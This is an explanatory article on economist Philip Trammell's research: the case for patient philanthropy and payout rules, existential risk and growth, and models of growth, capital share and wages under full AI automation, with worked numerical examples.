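# Philip Trammell's work on patient philanthropy, economic growth and artificial intelligence

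## Who Philip Trammell is and the economics his work relies on

Philip Trammell is an economist who works on long-run growth, the economic effects of artificial intelligence, and how donors who care about the distant future should time their giving. He is a senior researcher at Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI, and a research scholar at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab. According to his Epoch AI profile, he works at Stanford with the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones.

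Much of his writing covers three topics. He has argued for patient philanthropy, in which a donor invests charitable money for a long time, possibly centuries, to do more good later. He and the economist Anton Korinek have analyzed what happens to growth and wages when machines can do all work. He and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have argued that such automation would let wealth concentrate without limit unless governments tax it.

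### Career and publications

Trammell earned his doctorate in economics at Oxford, where he also worked at the Global Priorities Institute, a research center for philosophers and economists. His 2024 thesis, *Public goods in the short and long term*, contains three papers on the private funding of public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay. He then moved to Stanford as a postdoctoral researcher. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, he worked there mainly on the theory of machines that can do essentially all work. In 2025, he and Zach Mazlish organized a course on the economics of transformative AI.

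He posts his papers on his personal website and his essays on a Substack newsletter, *Philosopher count*, whose tagline calls him a "wannabe quantitative sidekick to a philosopher king". His early papers are mostly about giving. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) is about the choice between spending now and investing, and *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021) is about funders who differ in patience. A long interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours covers the same topics for a general audience. According to Forethought's short biography of Trammell, his research on giving prompted the creation of the Patient Philanthropy Fund.

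Trammell's work on automation begins with *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a literature review written with Korinek. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with Patel, appeared in December 2025. Its sequel, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), is about whether a taste for human performers and human service could keep workers' share of income high. In June 2026, he and Anson Ho wrote for Epoch AI about proposals for redistributing income after artificial general intelligence. In July, he wrote a report alone on whether millions of automated researchers could divide up their work.

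In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, the first essay on the Substack, Trammell also used interest rates and the value of a statistical life to estimate how much better off people have become. The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) developed the method and found that lifetime well-being in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas conventional calculations give roughly a doubling. The estimate is very sensitive to the choice of interest rate. If the right rate is four percentage points above the rate on Treasury bills, the same method gives a fall of more than half.

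### Existential Risk and Growth

People who fear that new technology could destroy civilization often want to slow it down. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) asked whether slowing down lowers the chance that a catastrophe *ever* happens, not just the chance that it happens this year. (Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the original version alone and thanked Trammell for his mentorship.) Suppose each level of technology carries some yearly probability of catastrophe, the hazard rate. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over all future time, and the probability of lasting survival is *e* raised to minus that sum. Faster progress means less time at each level, so the sum shrinks, provided it was finite. If the hazard rate never falls toward zero fast enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed. In the paper, growing wealth brings risk down. Richer people lose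 less by giving up a unit of consumption and have a more valuable future to protect, so a planner spends more on safety. Risk therefore rises with technology and later declines, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, and faster growth makes the decline come sooner.

This depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the model, lasting survival is possible only if each doubling of consumption cuts the worth of a further unit by more than half. Holding consumption fixed and putting all new productive capacity into safety must also be able to lower risk, and policy must at least eventually come close to the planner's balance between consumption and safety. With illustrative parameters that put today's hazard rate at 0.1% a year, Trammell and Aschenbrenner get a survival probability of about 65%, and a ten-year leap forward in technology adds only about 0.7 percentage points.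 The leap must include all technologies, since speeding up dangerous ones without protective ones can raise total risk. If the danger comes from inventing technologies rather than having them, faster progress has an ambiguous effect on risk. According to a summary of *High risk, low reward* by the philosopher David Thorstad, he objected that the 2020 version tied risk to consumption when technology is the likelier source. The 2024 version ties risk to technology directly. Trammell raises a remaining doubt in his essay on the value of a statistical life, where he points out that new products can keep extra consumption valuable, in which case growth need not keep raising concern for safety. The December 2025 version still concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

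### Capital, interest and the capital share

Trammell's arguments about automation depend on how income is divided between workers and the owners of capital. He uses "capital" to mean everything productive other than human labor, including the chair and scissors in a barber shop, the equipment in a factory, and eventually robots. The interest rate is the income that a unit of capital earns in a year. It should roughly equal the marginal product of capital, which is the extra output from one more unit. If $100 of additional machinery raises yearly output by $5, net of wear, the interest rate is about 5%.

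The capital share is the fraction of total income that goes to owners of capital, and the labor share is the fraction that goes to workers. The capital share equals the interest rate times the amount of capital, divided by total income. When owners accumulate more capital, they earn income on more of it, but each unit may earn less. Whether the capital share rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

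Trammell and Patel explain the second effect with hammers and hands. A third hammer is less useful than the first two to someone with two hands. As hammers pile up, each is worth less, while hands become more valuable because every pair has plenty of tools. In the same way, accumulating capital lowers the interest rate and raises wages.

In their other image, a few people own all the oases in a desert and live well by selling water. Any one of them can gain by digging a new oasis, though the extra water slightly lowers the price for everybody. If they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price falls so far that the owners together earn less than before, despite selling more water, and the benefit goes to the people who drink it. With invented numbers, ten times as much water at a twentieth of the price brings in half the revenue.

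If owners can keep finding valuable new uses for each additional unit of a good, its price falls slowly as supply grows, and their combined income keeps rising. Trammell and Patel expect this of robots once robots no longer need people to work alongside them.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists summarize the difference between these cases with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily capital can replace labor in production. When capital per worker rises by 1%, the interest rate falls relative to the wage by about 1/σ percent. Capital income then changes relative to labor income by about 1 − 1/σ percent, because owners have 1% more capital per worker but earn relatively less on each unit.

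When σ = 1, the two effects cancel and the shares do not change. When σ is below one, capital and labor are gross complements, and accumulating capital lowers the capital share. When σ is above one, they are gross substitutes, and accumulating capital raises the capital share. Even in an economy where capital and labor are gross complements overall, machines may replace some workers in some tasks.

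A small made-up economy shows how much hangs on this number. The example is an illustration and not an estimate. Let output be

(0.4*K*^ρ + 0.6*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where *K* is capital, *L* is labor, and ρ = 1 − 1/σ. Labor stays at 1 throughout. With capital also at 1, output is 1 and the capital share is 40%, whatever the elasticity. Now let capital rise to 100. The capital share becomes

0.4 × 100^ρ / (0.4 × 100^ρ + 0.6).

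With ρ = −1 (an elasticity of 0.5), the numerator is 0.004 and the share is 0.004/0.604, or about 0.7%. With ρ = 0.5 (an elasticity of 2), the numerator is 4 and the share is 4/4.6, or about 87%. The table also shows the borderline case and the incomes used to calculate the shares.

| Capital | Elasticity | Output | Interest rate | Wage | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 40% |
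| 100 | 0.5 | 1.66 | 0.0001 | 1.64 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 1 | 6.31 | 0.025 | 3.79 | 40% |
| 100 | 2 | 21.2 | 0.18 | 2.76 | 87% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the owners are like the oasis owners. They hold a hundred times as much capital, but their total income has fallen from 0.40 to about 0.01. At an elasticity of 2, their income has risen to 18.4.

Wages rise in every case. At an elasticity of 2, the wage more than quadruples even as the labor share falls from 60% to 13%, so a large fall in the labor share does not by itself make workers poorer in absolute terms. But who receives most of the income then depends on who owns the capital.

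The formula assumes a constant elasticity, but in real economies it may vary. Trammell and Patel allow that a first doubling of the capital stock might barely reduce the usefulness of capital, for instance after a war has destroyed machines that workers still know how to use, while later doublings might reduce it by more than half.

### Pure time preference

Capital accumulates when people save, and how much they save depends partly on how they weigh the present against the future. Pure time preference means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. At a rate of 2% a year, a benefit a century away counts for about 14% as much as the same benefit today, while at a rate of zero it counts in full.

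People also have other reasons to discount. The future benefit may never arrive, or the recipients may be richer by then and get less out of an extra dollar. A patient funder, in Trammell's sense, can discount for both reasons and still have little or no pure time preference. This matters for philanthropy because a donor who is more patient than other savers may want to keep investing when those savers would prefer to spend.

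Patience also matters in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of catastrophic risk, where a planner with less pure time preference values the future of civilization more and gives up more consumption to protect it. They find that a proportional rise in the level of technology affects safety policy in much the same way as a proportional cut in the discount rate, so getting richer can partly substitute for becoming more patient.

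### Steady growth and steady shares

Trammell's arguments about automation start from two facts about rich economies. First, countries at the technological frontier have long grown at a roughly constant rate; a conventional figure is 2% a year, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner use. Second, the division of income between capital and labor has been roughly stable. Capital's share in developed countries has moved between about 20% and 40%, and labor receives the rest. In 1939, John Maynard Keynes called this stability "one of the most surprising, yet best-established, facts" in economic statistics.

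This is surprising because capital per worker has grown enormously over the same period. If capital and labor are gross complements, as Trammell and most economists believe, that growth alone should have lowered the capital share, as in the second row of the table. The usual explanation is that technology has mostly saved labor, so that each worker counts for more in production. If capital in the example rises to 100 while better technology makes the one worker as productive as a hundred, then output is 100, the wage is 60, the interest rate is still 0.40, and the capital share is still 40%.

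That balance would be a coincidence if capital could easily replace workers. If capital and labor are gross complements, the balance tends to restore itself. When capital accumulates faster than labor-saving technology advances, its return falls, which holds back its share until technology catches up. Trammell and Patel compare capital and labor to left and right shoes. Spending on the two stays in proportion because each is of little use without the other. The balance has recently shifted somewhat toward capital, whose share has reached as much as 44% in the US nonfarm business sector.

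## The case for investing charitable money and giving it later

If a donor invests $1,000 at 5% a year, it grows to about $130,000 in 100 years and $17 million in 200. Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) gave roughly these figures in the introduction to their 80,000 Hours interview with Trammell. Waiting could therefore let a donor do much more good, but that depends on how fast the cost of providing a given benefit rises. It rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar does less for them. If that cost also rose by 5% a year, the $130,000 would do only as much good as the original $1,000.

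### Other people's impatience

Trammell argues that the cost of helping people usually rises more slowly than investments grow, because most savers are impatient. Suppose the same benefit will cost 4% more next year. Savers who cared equally about both years would accept 4% interest, but if they discount next year's well-being by 2%, they will demand about 6%. A funder who doesn't discount future well-being can earn that 6% while costs rise by 4%, and so can do about 2% more good for each year it waits. Over a century at these rates, the fund grows about 340-fold and does nearly seven times as much good as it would have done if spent immediately.

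Land prices roughly illustrate the same impatience. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that a hundred-year lease costs about 90% of the price of owning the land outright. Someone who buys land and leases it out for a century therefore pays, on net, about a tenth of the price to own it after the lease ends.

He also tested the argument on a deliberately hard case. After 279 years at 4.4%, a fund is about 165,000 times larger, while people whose incomes grow by 2% a year are about 250 times richer. On his assumptions, giving the money to ordinary investors in rich countries then would create more welfare than giving it to the world's poorest people today. He doesn't recommend this. The example is meant to show that the argument can hold even after poverty ends. It holds only if extra consumption still has some value for very rich people, and it fails if helping the badly off matters more for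 its own sake.

*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* compares investment returns with income growth among the global poor. Income at the 10th percentile of the world's population grew by 2.62% a year over 35 years, while global shares returned about 5.2% a year after inflation over 125 years. If doubling a person's income halves the value of another dollar to them, the cost of providing the same benefit rises by 2.62% a year, and waiting does more good by a comfortable margin. The charity evaluator GiveWell sometimes assumes that the value falls faster, in which case the cost rises by nearly 4.2% a year and the margin shrinks to about one percentage point.

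### How much to spend each year

Even a very patient funder should usually spend something each year, because the first dollars spent each year do the most good. Let *r* be the interest rate and δ the rate at which the funder discounts later benefits, including any yearly risk of losing the fund. Let η be the approximate percentage by which the value of the next dollar falls when spending rises by 1%.

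A dollar invested for a year earns *r*, but the funder discounts the benefit by δ. Spending is well timed when the value of the next dollar falls by *r* − δ a year, since moving money between years then gains nothing. For that to happen, spending must grow by (*r* − δ)/η a year. The fund has to grow at the same rate to support it, and the funder can spend the rest of the return:

*r* − (*r* − δ)/η.

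*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives the same formula in another form, credits Trammell with the formulation, and traces the formula to the economist Frank Ramsey's 1928 work. The table applies it to a $100 million fund with *r* = 5% and η = 2.

| Discount rate δ | Share spent each year | Spending at the start | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | $4.0m | $6.6m | $10.9m |
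| 0.1% | 2.55% | $2.55m | $8.7m | $29.6m |

The patient funder spends less for about 31 years and more after that. When η = 1, the formula reduces to δ, so a funder who discounts by 1% a year should spend 1% of the fund each year. In 2020, Trammell used this version to judge the spending rate of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. He estimated that the movement was spending about 5% of its assets a year, which he thought was a little high. He also saw a one-in-three chance that he would later wish he had recommended saving less.

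The rule assumes constant interest rates and costs. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell lets them vary over time and considers what other funders will do.

### Two funders who differ in patience

In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell studies funders who have fixed budgets for the same public good and care about total spending on it, whoever pays. If they share a discount rate, their combined spending is the same as a single funder's would be. If one is even slightly more patient, then in the simplest versions of the model the impatient funder pays for everything at first while the patient one only invests, and later the patient one pays for everything.

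The patient funder thinks the impatient one spends too much now and leaves too little for later. The patient funder can shift overall spending toward later years by saving its own money. The impatient funder then has less reason to save, because the patient funder will cover those years.

Using the numbers from the table, suppose each funder has $100 million and both commit to a schedule at the outset. The impatient funder starts at $6.6 million a year, instead of the $4 million it would spend alone, and runs out after about 24 years. By then the patient fund has grown to $325 million. It begins to pay out 2.55% a year, or $8.3 million, which is what the impatient funder was spending at the end.

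Both funders could do better than this. The impatient funder would lose almost nothing by moving a little spending from its first year to its last, and the patient funder would value the change. In return, the patient funder could move some of its later spending to earlier years. But neither has a reason to make these changes when they commit separately.

The impatient funder gains if it commits first and the patient funder then responds. It can spend even faster and run out sooner, knowing that the patient funder will step in earlier. Trammell calls this a first-mover advantage.

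In the dynamic game, the funders make no binding commitments and can react to everything spent so far. The impatient funder keeps a similar advantage because money already spent cannot be recovered. This version has many equilibria (outcomes in which neither funder gains by changing its own plan), and some are efficient. The funders can keep to a schedule that suits both because if either broke it, they would return to the worse outcome.

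Patience is worth most to a small patient funder. In the simultaneous version, a patient funder with $1 million would wait about 127 years before spending if the impatient funder had $100 million. By the patient funder's own measure, a dollar invested until then does about 39 times as much good as a dollar added to today's spending. This multiple grows without limit as the patient funder's share of the initial money shrinks toward zero. Trammell concludes that such a funder would give up almost its whole budget for the chance to spend the rest patiently, while a small impatient funder would not make the equivalent trade.

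The length of the wait depends heavily on the assumptions. With equal budgets, changing η from 2 to 1 lengthens it from 24 years to about 114. Trammell roughly estimates 50 years for a perfectly patient funder who shares a narrow cause with one equally rich funder of ordinary impatience. If the cause is human consumption in general, the fund must first grow to a large fraction of world wealth, which might take on the order of a thousand years. He accepts that such a fund would probably never reach that size, even though waiting would give the highest expected welfare.

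### Legal minimum payouts

US foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets each year, so a foundation earning a 5% return cannot grow. The patient funder in the table would pay out about half as much, and in the two-funder game it would pay out nothing for decades. Trammell therefore considers payout minimums very harmful from a patient funder's point of view.

The dispute also covers donor-advised funds, accounts in which donors commit money to charity and decide later where it goes. Trammell keeps his own charitable money in one. In 2021, when such accounts in the US held almost $150 billion, Senators Angus King and Charles Grassley introduced a bill to impose payout requirements on them.

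The legal scholar Brian Galle questions why the public should support slow spending at all. Donors can typically deduct their gifts immediately, no matter how long the money then goes unspent, and its investment earnings go untaxed while urgent needs remain. Trammell's model shows what a patient funder loses under a spending minimum, but it doesn't address whether taxpayers should subsidize the delay. Efforts to make the largest US donors give faster continue, and the nonprofit consultancy Bridgespan (2026) reviewed a range of them in July 2026.

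### Whether a fund can last

Governments may seize a fund held for centuries, or later trustees may use it for other purposes. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that he had taken a cursory look at institutions whose founders meant them to last and gave them fairly clear values. He tentatively put the combined risk at 0.5% a year, which implies a typical life of about 200 years. Adding that to the patient funder's δ raises its yearly spending only from 2.55% to 2.8%. But if the risk exceeds the impatience built into interest rates, waiting loses more than it gains.

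The estimate leaves out family trusts, which have mostly done badly. In one case, Holdeen set up a trust that was supposed to pay his descendants in a thousand years. His children sued and got the money, partly by arguing that the trust would take over the world. Trammell thinks a charitable foundation would not be much like a family trust. That is reasonable, but leaving out the worst cases makes the record look better.

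Islamic charitable endowments, or waqfs, are a closer comparison. Trammell says they came to own between a tenth and a third of the economy in places such as Egypt and the Ottoman Empire, and many carried out their missions for a long time before they were ended by expropriation or the First World War. When a critic cited failed waqfs as evidence against long-lived funds, he replied that even a billion failures would be compatible with a non-negligible chance that a new one survives a millennium. His reply is strongest where a single confiscation ended many waqfs, because those failures are not independent, but they are still a reason to raise the estimated yearly risk of failure.

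Uncertainty about the risk favors waiting. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%, a fund has about a 42% chance of lasting 200 years. If the risk is known to be the average of the two, the chance is 12%. Similar reasoning applies to uncertain investment returns, although a fund that grows enormously does less good with each dollar.

Howie Lempel, one of the interviewers, pointed out that a fund's success might provoke expropriation. If so, the history of smaller funds is a poor guide. To guard against this, Trammell prefers that many donors keep separate funds and coordinate their spending. Each fund would be a smaller target, but a hostile government could still tax or regulate all of them.

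A fund can also follow its founder's wishes too closely. The Rhodes Scholarships, for example, were originally open only to men. Lechterman (2023), in *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, discusses this kind of control by past donors as the problem of the "dead hand". Letting trustees revise a fund's aims reduces this risk but makes drift easier, and Trammell has no firm view on how much freedom trustees should have.

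Trammell suggested in 2020 that a fund with a long horizon might earn more because it can wait out bad decades. Dickens (2022), in *Should Patient Philanthropists Invest Differently?*, found no theoretical reason for patient funders to invest differently from anyone else. In practice, he thought they should favor risky and illiquid assets only slightly more. The case for waiting therefore has to rest mainly on ordinary investment returns.

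### Chances that exist only now

Humanity might not survive to use the money. Trammell replies that a known risk of extinction should also raise interest rates. If everybody sees a 1% yearly risk, savers will demand about one percentage point more, which roughly compensates the patient funder. He grants that markets may not work this way. Without any compensation, an extra 1% risk would raise the patient funder's yearly spending modestly, from 2.55% to 3.05%. The conclusion is very different if money spent now can reduce the risk, because by waiting the funder gives up a chance to prevent a permanent loss.

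Some people believe that we live at the "hinge of history", a period that will determine humanity's whole future. Trammell replies that if this period lasts a few centuries, donors would still have time to invest. Spending heavily now makes sense if this year or decade is unusually important compared with the rest of a fund's likely life. He also expects later donors to know more, just as today's donors know about germs and bed nets, which donors in 1820 did not.

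*Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* argues that the case for waiting does not apply straightforwardly to longtermist giving, which aims to improve the distant future, and tentatively recommends spending over saving at current levels. Some spending also builds future resources, which complicates the choice. Trammell counts recruiting new donors as investment, provided that the recruits will also save or recruit instead of spending everything the next year.

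### Bouchard's two arguments

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, starts from what poor people would choose for themselves. Suppose a donor with $10 billion can earn 7% a year. The donor could give the money to poor people now, and they could invest it and have $8.68 trillion in a century. Or the donor could invest it and give them the same sum then. If the donor waits, the recipients gain nothing extra and can't use the money in the meantime. If they would rather spend it immediately, Bouchard says, that is probably because spending it benefits them more.

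Trammell replied that recipients will save too little for their descendants, so funders should do what is best for both groups by being "more patient than they prefer". This is openly paternalistic toward living recipients, and how convincing it is depends on whether funders may override their choices for the sake of people not yet born. One commenter also raised an empirical objection, citing trials of cash transfers in which a durable tin roof returned at least 19% a year, far more than shares. Trammell's general answer to such cases is that the high returns do not last. A family that buys a roof does not keep finding equally good investments, and eventually its gains grow no faster than the economy.

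Bouchard also argues from the cost of saving a life. At $5,500 a life, $10 billion saves about 1.8 million lives today. If poor countries become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life there in a century might cost $7.5 million, so the $8.68 trillion would save about 1.2 million. Bouchard acknowledges that the result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the future cost were half as high, waiting would save 2.3 million. At $3,000 a life today, the low end of GiveWell's range, giving now would save 3.3 million, more than waiting would save at either future cost.

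Trammell answered that, by his argument, giving later is probably better until patient funders control a large share of the money for the cause. The argument doesn't single out a wait of 100 years. He also gives the hypothetical example of a country that would otherwise stagnate for 200 years. Spending $1 million now has a 1% chance of starting growth that doubles its people's welfare, while spending the invested proceeds in a century has a 4% chance. Waiting halves the years of benefit but quadruples the chance, so it does twice as much expected good. If the country would soon start growing anyway, giving now is better. Trammell advises delaying some, but not all, of today's spending on global poverty.

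Bouchard also fears that patient funds would gather enough power to threaten democracy, and that governments would ban them before they did. When asked in 2020 about concentrated power, Trammell said that people of all values should think about saving, since others will if they don't, but his advice does little to help people who have nothing to save.

### Whether fast AI progress changes the advice

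In 2020 Trammell made an exception for AI. He said that if it was likely to transform society within about a decade, donors had an important but brief opportunity to spend. AI might also make everyone so rich that there would be little left for later charity to do. But it could also strengthen the case for waiting, by raising investment returns and helping institutions protect their property and keep to their purposes for much longer.

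In December 2025, Bouchard asked, among other doubts, what the case for patience has to assume about transformative AI. Trammell answered the doubts together, saying that such considerations probably did not outweigh his central point about impatience, but adding, "But they might." He gave no separate judgment on AI, so he did not withdraw his earlier exception. By his 2020 reasoning, a donor who expects transformative AI within ten years should spend a lot now.

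### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge, an organization that encourages entrepreneurs to give to charity, has put the idea into practice with its Patient Philanthropy Fund. According to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, the fund invests in order to make grants that safeguard and improve the long-term future. Anyone can contribute to the fund, which began as a special trust within the organization's UK entity, with a management committee of specialists in the timing of giving.

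The fund started with $1 million. Founders Pledge plans to make it a separate charity once it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it then holds at least $10 million. At 5% a year, $1 million would take about 47 years to become $10 million, so meeting the ten-year target depends almost entirely on new donations.

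## What happens to growth and wages when machines can do all work

Trammell's 2020 advice to donors left open how AI would affect investment returns and incomes. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) reviewed what economic models imply about such questions and listed outcomes ranging from slower growth to infinite output at a finite date. They issued a version under the same title through the US National Bureau of Economic Research (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), revised it in September 2025, and published it in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026.

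Trammell and Korinek survey other economists' models and give no probabilities for any of the scenarios, but their wording has become firmer. In an earlier abstract, they wrote that automating production "typically" speeds up growth and lowers the labor share. By 2025, they wrote that it does so "robustly", while automating research alone may not be enough to transform the economy.

### Robots that build robots

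Today, extra machines are of limited use without people to work with them. Suppose instead that robots can make everything, including more robots. If there are *K* robots and each produces *A* units a year, then output is

*Y* = *AK*.

If output is measured in robots, *A* is the number of new robots that one robot can build in a year. If people save a share *s* of output and turn it into robots, they add *sAK* robots a year, and the number of robots grows at the rate *sA*, even without new technology. For example, if each robot can build half a robot a year and people save 40% of output, the economy grows by 20% a year, ignoring wear.

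If technology also improves, growth accelerates, because each improvement makes robots multiply faster from then on. If *A* rises by 2% a year, for example, the growth rate of the robot population also rises by 2% a year, from 20% to about 40% after 35 years and 80% after 70. In today's economy, steady technical progress produces only steady growth because labor remains scarce.

Labor's share of income falls toward zero because the output of machines grows much faster than what workers add. This happens as long as capital and labor become gross substitutes, even if robots don't match people perfectly.

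As capital accumulates, wages rise, which makes replacing workers more attractive even if the price of robots stays the same. In a simple model that Trammell and Korinek use, with a capital share of one third, firms start building robots once capital per worker exceeds half the cost of a robot that can do a worker's job. They conclude that full automation will probably become profitable eventually if such robots are possible at any price, and that governments would find it very hard to steer technology away from it forever.

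Automating *most* tasks has a much weaker effect than automating all of them. If tasks are gross complements, the ones that still need people limit output, and workers crowd into them. Each time the range of human tasks halves, twice as much labor goes into each remaining task, which tends to raise wages. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fitted a model of this kind to US history. In their preliminary results, output under faster automation is only 4% higher than under steady growth by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060.

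### Land and other fixed resources

Robots need land, energy and minerals, which people can't multiply in the same way. Call all of these land, and suppose that it always receives the same share of income. Let α be the exponent on capital in production, so that 1% more capital raises output by α percent. In steady growth, capital grows as fast as output, so

growth of output = technical progress + α × growth of output,

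and growth therefore equals technical progress divided by 1 − α. Before automation, α is about one third, and a constant population grows richer at 1.5 times the rate of technical progress. If robots replace labor and land keeps 5% of income, α is 0.95 and the multiple is 20. With technical progress of 1% a year, growth goes from 1.5% to 20%.

Land therefore stops growth from accelerating forever but still allows a huge increase. The size of the increase depends heavily on land's share. At 10%, the multiple would be 10. If land is a gross complement to everything else, its share rises toward 100% instead of staying constant, and growth eventually depends on getting more out of the same resources.

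Trammell and Korinek think that such a limit is far off. Less than 5% of income goes to natural resources, and that share shows no appreciable upward trend. Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

### Automating research alone

If machines can do research but production still needs people, the effect depends on two numbers, λ and β. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of technical progress by 2^λ, where λ is usually below one because researchers duplicate each other's work. Ideas also get harder to find as technology advances, so each doubling of the level of technology divides the rate of progress by 2^β.

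With human researchers, steady technical progress requires a growing population because research keeps getting harder. Technology and output per person then grow at λ/β times the rate of population growth. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated λ/β at about one third, so population growth of 1% a year supports technical progress of about 0.33% a year.

If machines do the research, better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, which do more research. The research workforce now grows at the rate of population growth plus the rate of technical progress. The steady rate of technical progress becomes λ/(β − λ) times population growth. In the example, this multiple rises from one third to one half, so technical progress rises from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. With a constant population, growth still fades away.

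The first few years could look very different. By one estimate of the brain's computing power, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as the brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the chips' total computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Trammell and Korinek point out that even a temporary burst of research could bring forward the automation of everything else.

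The burst would also be self-reinforcing if λ exceeded β, because each advance would then enable more than enough research to find the next one. There is some evidence from computing that λ does exceed β. Chip efficiency has doubled about every 18 months while the industry's research workforce has grown only a fifth as fast, which suggests a λ/β of about 5. For software, the computation needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, which is also faster than the number of researchers has grown, so the ratio is above one.

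A company can copy its best AI researcher, whereas a growing human profession has to recruit less able people. Correcting for this raises the general estimate of λ/β from one third to about three fifths. Larger AI systems might also combine more ideas at once than separate human brains can.

These figures may overstate the potential. The chip estimate assumes that the industry borrowed nothing from research elsewhere. Some experiments must be done one after another, so beyond some point extra researchers add little. AI may also need data from real economic activity, and that data grows no faster than the economy. Firms invest in research to profit from an invention until a better one replaces it. If replacements came ever faster, those profits would vanish and firms would stop investing.

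### Automating production and research together

When machines do both, the two feedback loops reinforce each other. If capital grows in proportion to output, then a rise in *A* raises capital by a factor of *A* to the power 1/(1 − α). Capital does the research, so the rate of technical progress is proportional to

*A*^(λ/(1 − α) − β).

If the exponent is positive, progress speeds up as technology improves, and growth is hyperbolic. The condition is therefore λ/(1 − α) > β.

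With λ/β at one third, the condition holds only if α is above 2/3. It fails when α is one third, as in today's production, because λ/(1 − α) is then only half of β. When α is 0.95, λ/(1 − α) is almost seven times β, and the condition holds easily. So even under the pessimistic estimate for research, an explosion is possible once robots can do nearly all production.

If the exponent is 1, for example, each doubling of technology takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling took 10 years, the second 5 and the third 2.5, technology would double infinitely many times within 20 years. Trammell and Korinek don't take the infinity literally, since physics rules it out. But the economy could follow such a path until it reached some limit.

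More recent work suggests that explosive growth may not require full automation of production. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modeled several research sectors that improve each other's technology. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. Like the calculations above, this result depends on how strongly advances in one field help others.

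### Why wages could go either way

Total pay is output multiplied by the labor share, and full automation raises output but lowers the labor share. If output grows a hundredfold while the labor share falls from 60% to 6%, total pay rises tenfold. If the share instead falls to 0.3%, total pay halves.

Wages rise if capital and labor are gross substitutes but not perfect ones, because people are still useful in slightly different ways from machines, and having many machines makes people's work more valuable. The earlier made-up economy with an elasticity of 2 is an example.

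Wages stagnate if robots are perfect substitutes for workers and nothing else changes. Output is then *AK* + *BL*, where *K* is the amount of capital, *L* is the number of workers, and *A* and *B* are what each unit of capital and each worker can produce. Another worker adds *B* to output however many robots there are. Trammell and Korinek compare the robots to immigrants with the same skills as the existing population, whose arrival leaves wages unchanged once the capital stock has caught up.

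In *The Ambiguous Economics of Full Automation*, a pair of notes from February 2025, Trammell argued that full automation need not make workers poorer. He was answering the objection that nobody would pay a person a decent wage if a robot could do the job for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He replied that if a kilowatt-hour can do a person's work, electricity becomes very valuable, and its owners can get rich without workers losing anything. Robots that enter a single occupation do lower pay there, but they lower pay across the whole economy only if something else becomes scarce or moves away from workers.

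Land could hold wages down, because as robots multiply, each robot and each person has less of it to work with. If land receives 5% of income and all technical progress goes into machines, wages rise in the long run only if the elasticity of substitution between robots and people is below 20. If robots are perfect substitutes for people, wages fall toward zero.

Capital can also move away from workers. Suppose an economy has robot-only factories alongside workshops where people use equipment, and a third of the workshops' income goes to the equipment's owners. If robots become four times as productive, investors shift capital into the factories until each unit of workshop equipment earns four times as much as before. That leaves each worker with an eighth of the equipment and half the wage. To prevent the fall, workers' productivity has to grow at least half as fast as robots' productivity.

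Korinek had earlier helped calibrate a model in which wages first rise and then collapse to a low level as automation is completed. Trammell called the calculation misguided in his notes, and the 2025 version of the review includes his criticism. Other versions of the same production function fit past data equally well but imply different wages after full automation, so past data can't settle what those wages would be. The predicted early rise is more reliable because it depends on how today's economy works.

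### Whether GDP would show the change

In the models above, the economy in effect makes a single product. But real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of many goods, weighted by their current shares of spending. This average measures living standards reliably if people divide their spending in the same way whatever their income, but richer people spend on different things. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that this could break the link between automation and measured growth.

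His example begins with an economy that produces only food. Food output grows by 5% a year, so real GDP does too. Then somebody invents string quartets. Once there are enough performances to matter, their number grows by 1% a year. People have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music too, but real GDP growth falls to a weighted average of 5% and 1%.

The growth rate also keeps falling. People can enjoy only so much food, so extra food loses value quickly as it becomes abundant. Suppose the value of another unit of either good falls by about 2% whenever its quantity rises by 1%. Spending on food then falls by about 4% a year relative to spending on quartets. If the two start out equal, food's share of spending falls to 10% after 55 years. Growth is then 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1%, or 1.4%, and it continues to fall toward 1%.

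Taking the quartets away again would make real GDP fall. The economy would have the same food as if the quartets had never existed, but its real GDP would be lower. Real GDP therefore depends on how the economy's output changed over time as well as on what it produces now.

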